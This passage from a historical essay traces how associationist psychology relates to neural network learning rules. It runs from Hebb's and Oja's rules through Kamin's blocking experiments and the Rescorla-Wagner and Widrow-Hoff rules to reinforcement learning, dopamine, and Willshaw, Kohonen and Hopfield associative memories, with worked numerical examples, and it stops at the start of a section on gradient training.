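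Erkki Oja's 1982 correction stops the growth of the weights but doesn't fix the false alarm. Oja started from the idea of rescaling all of a unit's weights after each step so that their squares always add up to 1. In the storm example, the weights begin at 0 for lightning and 1 for thunder. After one storm they are about 0.09 and 0.996, and after many storms both are close to 0.71, because the thunder weight has to fall for the lightning weight to rise. Oja also proved that a unit with this rule learns to compute the first principal component of its inputs, the single weighted sum that preserves the most variation in the data. Statisticians calculate the same quantity to summarise large tables. With this correction, Hebb's rule is a useful way to find which inputs tend to vary together, and it needs neither labels nor a target. Networks that store patterns and complete them from a fragment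 also use Hebb's rule.

The formula doesn't quite express Hebb's postulate. At the first storm the lightning input has a weight of 0, so it takes no part in firing the cell. The postulate would therefore leave the connection unchanged, but the formula strengthens it because both ends were active. The formula requires only that two things are active at once. Bain and James set the same condition, and Hebb himself described it as old. Some later versions, such as the one in the Carnegie Mellon slides, come closer to Hebb's wording by adding that the output should follow the input after a slight delay, to separate causation from co-occurrence.

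### What Hebb took from earlier authors

Wang and Raj write in their table of milestones that Bain "inspired Hebbian Learning Rule". They also suggest that Hartley's vibrations "potentially inspired" it. Their text doesn't support the entry on Bain. In it, they write that Hebb's postulate closely resembles Bain's description, but that later authors may have overlooked Bain because he lacked confidence in his own theory. If later authors did overlook him, he is unlikely to have inspired Hebb's rule.

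Neuroscientists and psychologists took almost no notice of Bain's neural groupings, probably in part because he doubted the numbers. They ignored the idea even though, according to Bain, *Mind and Body* circulated widely in Britain and America and, in translation, on the Continent. Harper notes that historians have paid the book much less attention than Bain's two large textbooks, although it contains one of the first neural network models.

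There is better evidence for James's influence. Brown and colleagues report that both McDougall and Hebb used his laws of habit, association and memory in developing their own theories. This common source would explain why McDougall's rule and Hebb's are so similar, half a century apart, even though nobody was reading McDougall's. James also provides a weak link to the older associationists, because he quotes earlier versions of the law of contiguity by Hartley and Bain in a footnote. That footnote could have passed on their psychological law, that things experienced together come to mind together, but it did not contain Bain's diagram, his account of how connections strengthen, or his arithmetic.

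Pavlov, by contrast, wanted to free physiology from ideas borrowed from psychology, which he called "evil influences". Yet he too concluded that a path opens between two centres when they are active together. Perhaps he had absorbed more associationism than he cared to admit, or perhaps anyone who tries to explain learned connections in a brain made of cells and fibres will eventually think of this rule.

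Brown and colleagues conclude that Hebb did not believe he was saying anything new, and that he was combining other people's ideas into one explanation of learning. This seems to understate his contribution a little. His condition that one cell must help to fire the other is narrower than anything they quote from his predecessors, and with cell assemblies he used the old rule to explain much more. But engineers most often credit him with the idea that connections strengthen between units that are active together, and his predecessors did anticipate that. Bain had published it by 1873 and James by 1890, and Hebb, who had learned it partly from James, said that it was old.

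## Conditioning theory and the error-correcting rule

Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whenever the units at its two ends are active together. If animals learned that way, any sound that regularly came just before a shock would come to frighten them. Until the late 1960s, most psychologists who studied conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event goes with another, assumed that animals learned in roughly this way. Then three lines of experiment on rats showed that contiguity, or closeness in time, is not sufficient for learning and not always necessary. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a new rule to explain such results. Their rule is almost the same as one that two engineers had published in 1960 for training networks, and it is the closest formal match between an associationist theory and a neural network.

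### Three experiments against contiguity

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, asked what an animal learns about a new cue when it already knows what another cue means. He taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. While they pressed, he sometimes turned on a noise or a light for three minutes and followed it with a half-second electric shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so he measured fear with a ratio:

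suppression ratio = presses during the cue ÷ (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.50 means that the cue made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether. At the end, Kamin turned on the light by itself:

| First stage | Second stage | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials of noise and shock | 8 trials of noise, light and shock | 0.45 |
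| None | 8 trials of noise, light and shock | 0.05 |
| 24 trials of noise and shock | None | 0.44 |

The rats in the first two rows received the same eight pairings of light and shock. Those without earlier training were very afraid of the light, but those already trained with the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never encountered it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Kamin also found it when he trained rats with the light first and added the noise later.

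Kamin first guessed that the rats did not notice the added light. He dropped this idea after looking at 153 rats on the trial when the light first appeared. Their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the light had affected them. Perhaps they learned nothing about it because the noise already predicted the shock. To give the light something new to predict, he made the shock four times as strong when he added the light, and the ratio for the light fell to 0.14. Rats that had received the strong shock from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36, so the change in the shock, rather than its strength, explains why the other rats learned about the light.

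To explain all these results, Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a cue only if the shock that follows surprises it. He tested this by giving rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after the usual one on trials with both cues. The rats did learn about the light, but he could not yet tell whether the surprise made them think back to it or made them more alert on the trials that followed.

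In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (1968), Rescorla varied how often rats were shocked in the absence of a cue, the conditioned stimulus (CS). The rats heard twelve two-minute tones in each two-hour session. One group received twelve shocks per session at random times, and an average of 2.4 of these fell during a tone because the tones filled a fifth of the session. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks outside the tones. A third group received an average of 2.4 shocks per session at random times. Later, when the tone sounded while the rats were pressing for food, only the second group slowed down, although the first had experienced as many pairings of tone and shock.

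In a second experiment, with 80 rats, he set the probability of a shock separately for two-minute intervals with and without the tone. The rats' fear of the tone increased with the probability of a shock during it and decreased with the probability of a shock without it. They showed little or no fear when the two were equal. Rats with a 10% chance of a shock during the tone and no shocks otherwise were more afraid of it than rats with a 40% chance all the time. Rats did learn to fear the tone when shocks also occurred without it, as long as those shocks were less likely than shocks with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy simplifies this result by saying that rats learn nothing about a tone if shocks also occur without it.

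In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling had shown that it also matters which events go together. Their rats drank sweet water that came with a light and a noise, and then received either a shock or X-rays that made them ill. Garcia (1981) recalls that the shock made rats avoid "bright, noisy water" but not sweet water, while the illness did the opposite. Several journals rejected the paper. The researchers repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and the rats connected shock with size and illness with taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later history, notes that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. Other researchers found that rats would avoid a taste even if the illness began up to twelve hours after they tasted it.

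Pavlov thought that any natural phenomenon could become a cue for any response. Kamin and Rescorla showed that an animal may fail to learn about a cue that reliably occurs close to a shock, and research on taste showed that it may learn about a cue that occurred many hours before an illness.

### Rescorla and Wagner's change to Hull's formula

The best-known mathematical theory of learning at the time came from the American behaviourist Clark Hull. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he assumed that each rewarded trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the present strength of an association and its maximum:

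change in strength = rate × (maximum − strength of this association)

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a maximum of 1, an association's strength is 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. This produces the familiar learning curve, which is steep at first and then levels off. Hull's associations have a maximum strength, unlike the connections in Bain's and Hebb's theories.

But each association grows regardless of the others. The teaching text *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* calls this the assumption of independence. If so, a rat that has already learned about a light should learn about an added tone as fast as any other rat, and the tone should also reach 0.89 after ten trials. Kamin's experiments showed otherwise.

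Rescorla and Wagner changed one term:

change in a cue's strength = rate × (maximum − total strength of all the cues present)

The maximum depends on the outcome, and it is 0 when nothing follows the cue. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected from all the cues together. Here is blocking with the same rate and maximum, with ten trials of the light alone followed by ten trials of the light and the tone together:

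| Trial | Prediction error | Light afterwards | Tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, trial 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | – |
| Light, trial 2 | 0.800 | 0.360 | – |
| Light, trial 10 | 0.134 | 0.893 | – |
| Light and tone, trial 1 | 0.107 | 0.914 | 0.021 |
| Light and tone, trial 2 | 0.064 | 0.927 | 0.034 |
| Light and tone, trial 10 | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.053 |

When the tone is added, the light already predicts most of the shock. The two cues share the small remaining error, and the tone's associative strength ends near 0.05. Without the earlier training, both cues start at 0, share the whole error equally and end at 0.5 each.

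The rule also fits several of Kamin's other results. If the stronger shock raises the maximum from 1 to 2, the error on the first trial with both cues is 1.11 instead of 0.11, and the tone ends at about 0.55. The rule predicts that blocking will disappear if the experimenter presents the light without shock until the rat no longer fears it, and only then adds the tone, and Kamin found that it did. He found that presenting the light without shock after the trials with both cues made no difference. The rule predicts this too, because it changes the strength of only the cues that are present.

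The rule can also make a cue's strength negative. In one experiment, Kamin trained rats to fear a noise, then presented the noise and a light together without shock. After eight such trials the ratio for the combination was 0.41, so the rats had almost stopped fearing it. The noise alone still produced a ratio of 0.17, compared with 0.33 in rats that had heard the noise without the light during the trials without shock. If the noise begins at 1 and the light at 0, the rule lowers both equally until they add up to 0, which leaves the noise at 0.5 and the light at −0.5. The light has become a safety signal, which keeps the rat from losing all its fear of the noise.

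Rescorla's experiments need one further assumption, that the box the rats are in is itself a cue and is always present. Over many trials, the strength of the box settles at the probability of a shock without the tone. The strengths of the box and the tone together settle at the probability of a shock with the tone, so that

strength of the tone = probability with the tone − probability without it

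The difference between the chance of a shock during the tone and at other times is 0 for rats with a 40% chance of a shock at all times, and 0.1 for those with a 10% chance during the tone and none otherwise. In 1968 Rescorla suggested that shocks during the tone create fear of it and that shocks at other times create the opposite. He thought it "perhaps fortuitous" that the two effects cancelled out when the probabilities were equal. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule they have to cancel out. Hume's view that expectation follows the proportion of past cases is correct for a single cue, but when other cues are present the rule subtracts what they already predict.

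The rule does not fit every result. When Kamin first added the light, his rats became a little less afraid, but the rule predicts no change, because a new cue has a strength of 0. Garcia's results are a bigger problem. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate is the product of one number for the cue and one for the outcome. If rats associate taste with illness more readily than with shock, illness must have the larger number, but if they associate light and noise with shock more readily than with illness, shock must have the larger number. To avoid this contradiction, the rule would need a separate rate for each pair of cue and outcome, and the theorist would have to put in the fact that the theory should explain.

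Other theorists proposed that what animals learn about a cue changes how effective it is. In Nicholas Mackintosh's theory of 1975, animals attend more to cues that predict well and less to those that predict poorly, so a rat in a blocking experiment learns to ignore the added cue. One of Kamin's experiments counts against this as an explanation of blocking. He took rats that had gone through the blocking procedure and trained them with the light alone. They learned to fear it faster than rats that were new to the light (median ratio 0.28 compared with 0.38). If they had learned to ignore the light, they should have been slower. Pearce and Hall (1980) nevertheless thought that theories should explain how the effectiveness of the cue, the outcome or both changes with experience. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has remained the starting point for such theories. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread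 influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list uses of it in research on verbal learning, social psychology and the after-images of colours, and conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential.

### The engineers' version

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two electrical engineers at Stanford University, published their rule in 1960. They used it to train the Adaline ("adaptive linear neuron"), a device that multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. Their rule was

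change in weight = rate × (target − output) × input

If each of an Adaline's inputs is 1 when its cue is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is the total strength of the cues present. If the target is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, the Adaline's learning rule is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that an Adaline's inputs can also vary continuously, and that the target comes from outside the network. In conditioning, the shock or the food sets the target.

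The computer scientists Richard Sutton (not the philosopher John Sutton, who wrote about Descartes and Hartley) and Andrew Barto pointed out the match in 1981. They later described the two rules as "nearly identical". In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, they credit Widrow and Hoff with describing the rule first.

The Widrow-Hoff rule is a simple case of gradient training. If the loss is the square of the difference between the target and the output, its slope for each weight is −2 × (target − output) × input. Moving the weight a little against the slope gives the rule, with the 2 absorbed into the rate. In the first example of gradient training above, the weight rose from 0.02 to 0.118. That was a step of this rule with a rate of 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.98 × 1 is 0.098.

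Psychology did not anticipate this learning rule, because the version for networks came twelve years before the one for animals. Rescorla and Wagner arrived at theirs by trying to explain experiments such as Kamin's. The most likely reason for the match is that both pairs of researchers wanted a sum of several inputs to approach a correct value in small steps, and the formula is the simplest way to do that.

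Dawson (2008) showed that the Rescorla-Wagner model is formally equivalent to the perceptron, the trainable network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. He also showed that the two can still predict different results for some conditioning experiments because their step-by-step procedures differ.

### What one layer of weights cannot learn

Suppose food follows cue A and cue B when each appears alone, but never when they appear together. Animals can learn this, but neither rule can. No food arrives between trials, so the strength of the box must be 0. Then A and B must each have a strength of 1, and together they predict 2 when the right answer is 0. If the four cases (no cue, A, B and both) are equally common, the rule ends up predicting about 0.5 in all of them, so it can't distinguish the cases with food from those without.

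One remedy is to treat the combination as a third cue, with a strength of −2. John Pearce proposed a more thorough version in 1987, in which animals learn about whole configurations of stimuli instead of their elements. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, as Bain found when he counted nerve cells. Thirty cues have more than a billion combinations. A theorist could include only the useful ones, but would have to know in advance which those are.

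Engineers faced the same limit. According to LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks*, early researchers had two classes of network. Networks with several layers, like McCulloch and Pitts's, were powerful, but their designers had to set the connections by hand. Networks that could learn, like Rosenblatt's perceptron and the Adaline, had no hidden units between input and output. Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, recall that after critics pointed out the weaknesses of such networks, most AI researchers turned to programs that manipulated symbols.

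Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem of A and B. One switches on if at least one cue is present, and the other only if both are:

| Cues present | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output (first unit minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These connections are easy to set by hand but harder for a network to learn. The Widrow-Hoff rule needs a target for each unit, and training supplies targets only for the output units, so the hidden units have none.

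Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made widely known in 1986, calculates an error for each hidden unit. A simple example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, without thresholds. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, so the hidden unit's activation is 0.5 and the output is 0.2. The target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. The error at the output is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.
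2. The second weight changes as in the Widrow-Hoff rule, by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, and rises to 0.44.
3. The hidden unit's share of the error is the output error multiplied by the old weight between them, 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32.
4. The first weight changes by 0.1 × 0.32 × 1 and rises to 0.532.

The new output is 0.532 × 0.44, or about 0.234, which is a little closer to 1. If the second weight had been negative, the hidden unit's share would have been negative too, and the first weight would have fallen. In a network with many layers, the procedure repeats the third step backwards through each layer. A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them. The procedure also multiplies each unit's share by the slope of its activation function. The all-or-none threshold has no useful slope, so engineers replaced it with functions that change gradually.

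Hidden units and backpropagation together let a many-layered network learn its own cues, which no conditioning theory could do. Rescorla, Wagner and Pearce had to decide what the cues were before their rules could adjust the strength of each one. A hidden unit may come to respond to a combination or a shape that nobody named, because doing so reduced an error several layers away. This way of learning is also where the resemblance to animals is weakest. Rothschild, who uses the match between the Rescorla-Wagner rule and gradient training to defend associationism, acknowledges that the learning algorithms of present-day AI have no known biological implementation.

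### From Thorndike's cats to reinforcement learning

Animal psychology had no obvious influence on the Widrow-Hoff rule, but its influence on reinforcement learning, another branch of machine learning, is well documented. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing, but is not given the correct action.

The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike, who studied under William James and called himself a connectionist. In 1898 he published experiments in which cats learned to escape from boxes by pressing a catch or pulling a loop. Walker (1992), in *A brief history of connectionism and its psychological implications*, explains that Thorndike thought getting out and eating fish "stamped in" a direct connection between what the cat had sensed and what it had done, without crediting the cat with any idea of what the action would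 achieve. In 1911 he turned this into the law of effect, under which a response becomes more likely in a situation where it brings satisfaction and less likely where it brings discomfort.

Walker compares Thorndike's law of effect with backpropagation, since in both the result of an action changes the connections behind it. But backpropagation computes a separate correction for each weight, while a cat rewarded with fish for escaping a puzzle box learns only that something it has just done was worth doing. Working out which action deserves the credit is one of the main problems of reinforcement learning.

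Early computer scientists took up Thorndike's kind of learning. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine that makes random choices when its next action is undetermined. A "pain" signal cancels those choices and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, with Skinner's advice, built a learning machine that simulated rats in a maze. Each artificial synapse had some probability of passing on a signal. When a simulated rat reached its goal, a reward given by hand strengthened the recently active connections.

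Modern reinforcement learning grew out of a project that the United States Air Force funded at the University of Massachusetts from 1977. Harry Klopf, the Air Force's engineer for the project, had proposed in 1972 that each nerve cell itself seeks a goal by trying to maximise some quantity. Barto and Sutton thanked him first in their final report, for bringing them "a set of ideas so rich in possibilities", and they tested his ideas against findings about animals. A long chapter of the report simulates conditioning, compares Hebb's rule with Widrow and Hoff's, and treats the latter and the Rescorla-Wagner model as a single "predictor". The report also covers instrumental conditioning, the type of learning that Thorndike studied. Conditioning research therefore clearly influenced this branch of machine learning, whose founders read the literature and built on it.

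They also improved on the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which treats each trial as a single moment and so cannot account for what happens within one. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell predicts food, with a strength of 0.89, and then hears a whistle followed by the bell, without any food. Dogs often begin to salivate at the whistle. But if the rule treats the whistle and the bell as cues on the same trial, the prediction is 0.89 and the outcome is 0, so the whistle should become a signal that no food is coming.

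Sutton and Barto's solution, temporal-difference learning, compares each prediction with the next one:

error = reward now + discount × next prediction − present prediction

The discount is a number up to 1 that, when below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If it is 1, the error when the bell follows the whistle is 0 + 0.89 − 0, or 0.89. With a rate of 0.2, the prediction for the whistle rises to 0.18, although there has been no food. A prediction can thus spread backwards, step by step, from the reward to earlier signs of it.

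The idea also had sources outside psychology. Richard Sutton noted in 1988 that Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program had already used the difference between its evaluations of successive positions. Reinforcement learning also borrowed from the engineering theory of optimal control.

A second device for dealing with delays, the eligibility trace, resembles Hull's idea that a stimulus leaves a fading trace in the animal that lasts until the reward. In reinforcement learning, the trace records how recently the program met a situation or took an action, and therefore how much a later error should change the prediction for it. If a trace keeps 90% of its size each second, about 35% remains after ten seconds and almost nothing after an hour. Such a trace could explain how a rat learns about a light that went off shortly before a shock, but not how it learns about a taste twelve hours before an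 illness, unless traces of taste fade much more slowly than others.

In 1994 Gerald Tesauro used temporal-difference learning to train a neural network that played backgammon, and DeepMind later extended the approach to video games, chess and Go. Such programs combine the two lines of work, using the difference between successive predictions as the error and backpropagation to distribute it over the weights. DeepMind's Go program also searched through possible moves before choosing one, a process that is not associative. Developers also use reinforcement learning to adjust chatbots.

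### The evidence from dopamine

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine-releasing nerve cells in monkeys. At first the cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate when it was due. In the formula, the errors at the time of the juice in these three cases are 1 − 0, 1 − 1 and 0 − 1. In 1997 Schultz and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, showed that the cells' activity closely follows the errors of temporal-difference learning.

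This is strong evidence because the same cells signal both kinds of surprise and do not respond to rewards the animal expects. But it is less independent than it seems, because Sutton and Barto had developed their method partly as a model of animal learning.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Vijay Namboodiri (2024) as an opponent of the prediction-error theory. Namboodiri and his colleagues think that animals learn the causes of rewards by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. If they are right, brains may not use temporal-difference learning, or at least not in the way most textbooks describe. Temporal-difference programs would work just as well and would still have come from animal psychology, but we would lose one of the best arguments that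 they learn as animals do.

### Does error correction still count as association?

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether the Rescorla-Wagner rule rescued associationism or departed from it. Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Randy Gallistel argue for the second view, because associationism's appeal was its simplicity and adding error correction gives that up. Fodor described the traditional theory as "bare-boned association", in which the strength of a connection depends on how often two things have occurred together. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is not a theory of that kind, because the blocked tone ends with a strength of 0.05 and the unblocked one with 0.5 after the same number of pairings with the shock.

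Rescorla replied, in effect, that the old theory was a poor description of conditioning. In 1988 he wrote that an animal learns relations among events and adjusts its picture of the world to reduce discrepancies, and he called the learning rule of connectionist networks "virtually identical" to his own. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes defines associative learning as the formation of an excitatory or inhibitory link between representations of events. The Rescorla-Wagner rule counts as associative learning under her definition because it produces such a link, whatever determines the link's strength.

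Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates associationism about learning from associationism about mental structure. The defenders are right that, under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the mind still stores only a strength for each pair, such as tone and shock, and no statement about how the two are related. Rescorla's rats seemed to compare two probabilities, but the rule produces the same behaviour without storing either probability as such. This is an achievement for associationism because it shows that links alone can produce what looks like statistical reasoning.

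The critics are right that the theory of learning has changed. In Hartley's, Bain's and Hebb's theories, whether a connection grows depends on what happens at its two ends. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also needs a total prediction from all the cues, a comparison of that prediction with the outcome, and some way for the result to reach every connection. Error correction does not answer Gallistel's further objection that a theory based on contiguity has to specify how close together in time two events must be. The interval seems to be seconds for a light and a shock but hours for a taste and an illness.

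The dispute also affects how much credit earlier authors deserve. If associative learning means error correction, its clearest statement for networks dates from 1960 and for animals from 1972. If it means that a connection strengthens whenever two things occur together, Bain and James described it well, but both would have wrongly expected Kamin's rats to fear the light.

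## Associative memory networks and how they differ from gradient-trained networks

The rule that Bain and James described explains conditioning poorly but works well for building a memory. From the 1960s, researchers used rules of this kind to design associative memory networks, which store patterns in their weights and recall a whole pattern from part of it. Of all neural networks, these come closest to what the older associationists described. Present-day AI networks learn by gradient training instead, but a mathematical match between the two kinds of network has made the contrast less clear since 2020.

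Levine's *Associative Learning and Synaptic Plasticity* distinguishes two meanings of "associative memory." It can mean linking separate items, as in conditioning or learning a list, or recalling a whole pattern from one part of it. Engineers have built networks for both.

### From holograms to matrices

One of the earliest of these networks grew out of optics. To make a hologram, an experimenter splits a laser beam in two, sends one beam through a transparent picture, and lets both beams meet on a photographic plate. Shining the other beam alone through the developed plate recreates the picture. Every point on the plate receives light from every point of the picture, so each part of the plate stores some information about the whole picture, and one plate can in principle store several pictures. Some researchers saw a likeness to Lashley's findings about memory in rats.

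Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at the University of Edinburgh, designed a similar memory that used a bank of resonators to store signals that unfold over time. He then looked for something simpler with two colleagues, and in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive as models of memory.

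Their associative net is a grid in which input lines cross output lines, with an open switch at each crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the net closes every switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. To recall the second pattern, someone activates the input lines of the first, and an output line comes on if closed switches connect it to all of them. Here is a net with three input lines (1, 2, 3) and three output lines (a, b, c):

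| Stored pair | Switches it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 → a and b | 1a, 1b, 2a, 2b |
| 2 and 3 → b and c | 2b, 2c, 3b, 3c |

If lines 1 and 2 are active, a and b each have two closed switches and come on, while c has only one and stays off. If 2 and 3 are active, b and c come on. The net recalls both pairs correctly even though they share switch 2b. Storing a third pair, 1 and 3 → a and c, closes the last two open switches, after which any input turns on all three output lines. A large net in which each pattern uses only a few lines can store many more pairs before this happens.

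The net needs a threshold that an output line must reach before it comes on. *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (Poggio, 2026) omits this rule and has an output line come on if any closed switch reaches it. In the example, that would turn on all three lines even with only two pairs stored. *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems* (Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö, 1981) includes the threshold.

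Two researchers published versions with graded weights in 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs made up of a key and some data:

weight = sum, over all stored pairs, of key element × data element

Multiplying an associative memory's weights by a key then returns the data stored with that key. The overlap of two keys is the sum of the products of their corresponding elements. If the keys have no overlap, the result is exact apart from a constant factor. Otherwise, the data come back mixed with traces of other memories, which engineers call crosstalk. In a simulation, Kohonen stored two pictures of 140 points each in 4,000 randomly placed memory elements, about a fifth of the number a complete matrix would need. Given a fragment of either picture, the memory recovered most of the whole.

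Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same product of two activities by asking which synaptic change makes a stored memory stand out best from the noise of other stored memories. He pointed out that this differs from simple strengthening by use because it depends on the activity of the cells at both ends of the synapse. Bain's rule differs from Spencer's in the same way.

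### What the designers said about earlier psychology

The associationists barely appear in the founding papers. The 1969 paper by Willshaw and colleagues has six references, all from the 1960s and mostly on holograms. *The Gradient's Don’t Forget About Associative Memories* describes Willshaw as expanding on the Lernmatrix, a learning device by the German engineer Karl Steinbuch, but the 1969 paper does not cite Steinbuch. Kohonen credited both Steinbuch and Willshaw.

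Willshaw said more about psychology in his doctoral thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971). He took his definition of "associative" from classical conditioning, as described in the learning theory of Pavlov's tradition. By this definition, a store is associative if, after an item is presented together with an address, the address alone can bring back the item.

Willshaw listed James Mill, Bain, Thorndike and Pavlov under local theories of memory, which give each memory its own place, whereas he aimed to build a distributed memory. He quoted Bain on "an independent nervous track for each separate acquisition", citing a 1953 work by Gomulicki. This is a fair reading of Bain, whose diagram sets aside a cell for each combination. Willshaw named Lashley, Hebb and the Gestalt psychologists among the forerunners of distributed memory. He did not mention Hartley, whom John Sutton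 later counted as one.

Hartley and Bain's tradition received more attention after the networks existed. Kohonen began a 1977 book by reviewing the "many divergent and often diffuse meanings" of association, because he knew of no single monograph that did so. In *Various Aspects of Memory*, Kohonen (1989) quoted Aristotle and cited Sorabji's translation, but the quotation is about memory and imagination and does not come from the chapter on recollection.

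Anderson's 1972 paper opens with a line from the *Dhammapada*, a Buddhist scripture, about how our thoughts make us what we are. In 1988 he and Edward Rosenfeld opened an anthology of neural network research with William James's chapter on association, according to the contents list of the bookseller TextbookRush. This shows that Anderson considered James a forerunner, but the anthology appeared sixteen years after his model, so it is weak evidence that James had helped him design it.

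### Hopfield's network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a weakness of the matrix memories. If the input is a mixture of 60% of one key and 40% of another, a linear memory returns a mixture of the two answers in the same proportions. Hartley had expected much the same of vibrations that share a region of the brain. Hopfield wanted a memory that would return only one of the answers.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier as an example. A good memory should retrieve the whole reference from only Wannier's name and the year, even if the name is misspelt "Vannier". His network does this with units that all connect to one another and each have two states, written here as 1 and −1.

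Suppose the network has four units and stores the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). By Hebb's rule, the weight between two units is the product of their values. It is 1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, which agree, and −1 between all the others. No unit connects to itself. Now someone presents (1, 1, −1, 1), in which the last unit is wrong. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them, adds up the results, and becomes 1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative:

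| Unit | Value presented | Total | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |

Only the last unit changes, and the network has recovered (1, 1, −1, −1). Repeating the calculation gives totals of 3, 3, −3 and −3, so no unit changes.

Hopfield's units update one at a time in random order. To show that they always come to rest, he defined a quantity called the energy:

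energy = −(sum, over all pairs of units, of weight × first value × second value)

The energy of the faulty pattern is 0 and that of the stored one is −6. As long as each weight is the same in both directions, no update can raise the energy, so the network keeps changing until it reaches a pattern whose energy no single change can lower. The same mathematics describes how the atoms in a magnet align, and Willshaw's thesis notes that Cragg and Temperley compared groups of nerve cells to magnets in 1954.

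The network also settles on patterns that nobody stored. The opposite pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), also has an energy of −6. If someone presents (1, −1, −1, 1), which is equally far from both, the result depends on which unit updates first. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with five stored patterns and started them in random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its opposite, 10% in a stable pattern with no obvious meaning, and 5% very close to a stored one. When he started the network no more than five units away from a stored pattern, it reached that pattern more than 90% of the time.

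Walker finds a precedent for associative memory networks in Sir William Hamilton, Aristotle's nineteenth-century champion. Hamilton held that all association is between parts and the wholes they belong to, which he called redintegration. This is a good description of recall in Hopfield's network. But Walker observes that few of the earlier theories explained how a network of connections would work. As for influence, Hopfield cited Hebb and the physiologist John Eccles for the type of synapse in his model, and none of his references is older than McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 work.

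### The storage limit

To store another pattern, the network adds the new products to the existing weights. Adding (1, −1, 1, −1) to the four-unit network cancels all the weights except those between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3, which become −2. Both patterns are still stable, but the network's response to the faulty (1, 1, −1, 1) now depends on whether unit 1 or unit 4 happens to update first. If unit 4 updates first, it switches to −1 and the network recovers the first pattern. If unit 1 updates first, it switches to −1 and the network settles on (−1, 1, −1, 1), the opposite of the second pattern.

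Interference is easier to calculate in a larger network. Suppose 100 units store random patterns and the network is in one of them. That pattern contributes 99 to each unit's total, with the correct sign. Each other pattern contributes the sum of 99 random values of +1 or −1. With 14 patterns, the typical size of the interference is √(13 × 99), or about 36, and it reverses the sign of the total for about 0.3% of units. With 30 patterns, the typical size is about 54, and about 3% of units are affected. Each unit that switches wrongly adds to the interference for the rest, so beyond a certain number of patterns the errors multiply until the network ends up in a very different state.

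Hopfield estimated from simulations with units of 0 or 1 that a network can store at most about 0.15 patterns per unit. Poggio gives 0.138 for units of 1 and −1. By these estimates, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 140 or 150 patterns. In Hopfield's network of 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half drifted to a state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up far from where they had started.

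An overloaded network loses its old patterns along with the new ones. Hopfield found that this could be avoided by keeping each weight between −3 and 3, so that new patterns gradually overwrite the oldest and the network keeps only recent ones. He also found that similar patterns interfere more. In a network of 100 units, two patterns that differed in 30 places usually both remained stable, but two that differed in 10 often merged into one.

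When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, he overloaded it so badly that none of the patterns was stable. But units changed state faster when he presented an unfamiliar pattern than a familiar one, so he could usually still tell the two apart.

These results settle the old dispute over shared traces. Glanvill feared that such traces would destroy one another, but this happens only when a network is above its storage limit.

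### How gradient training differs

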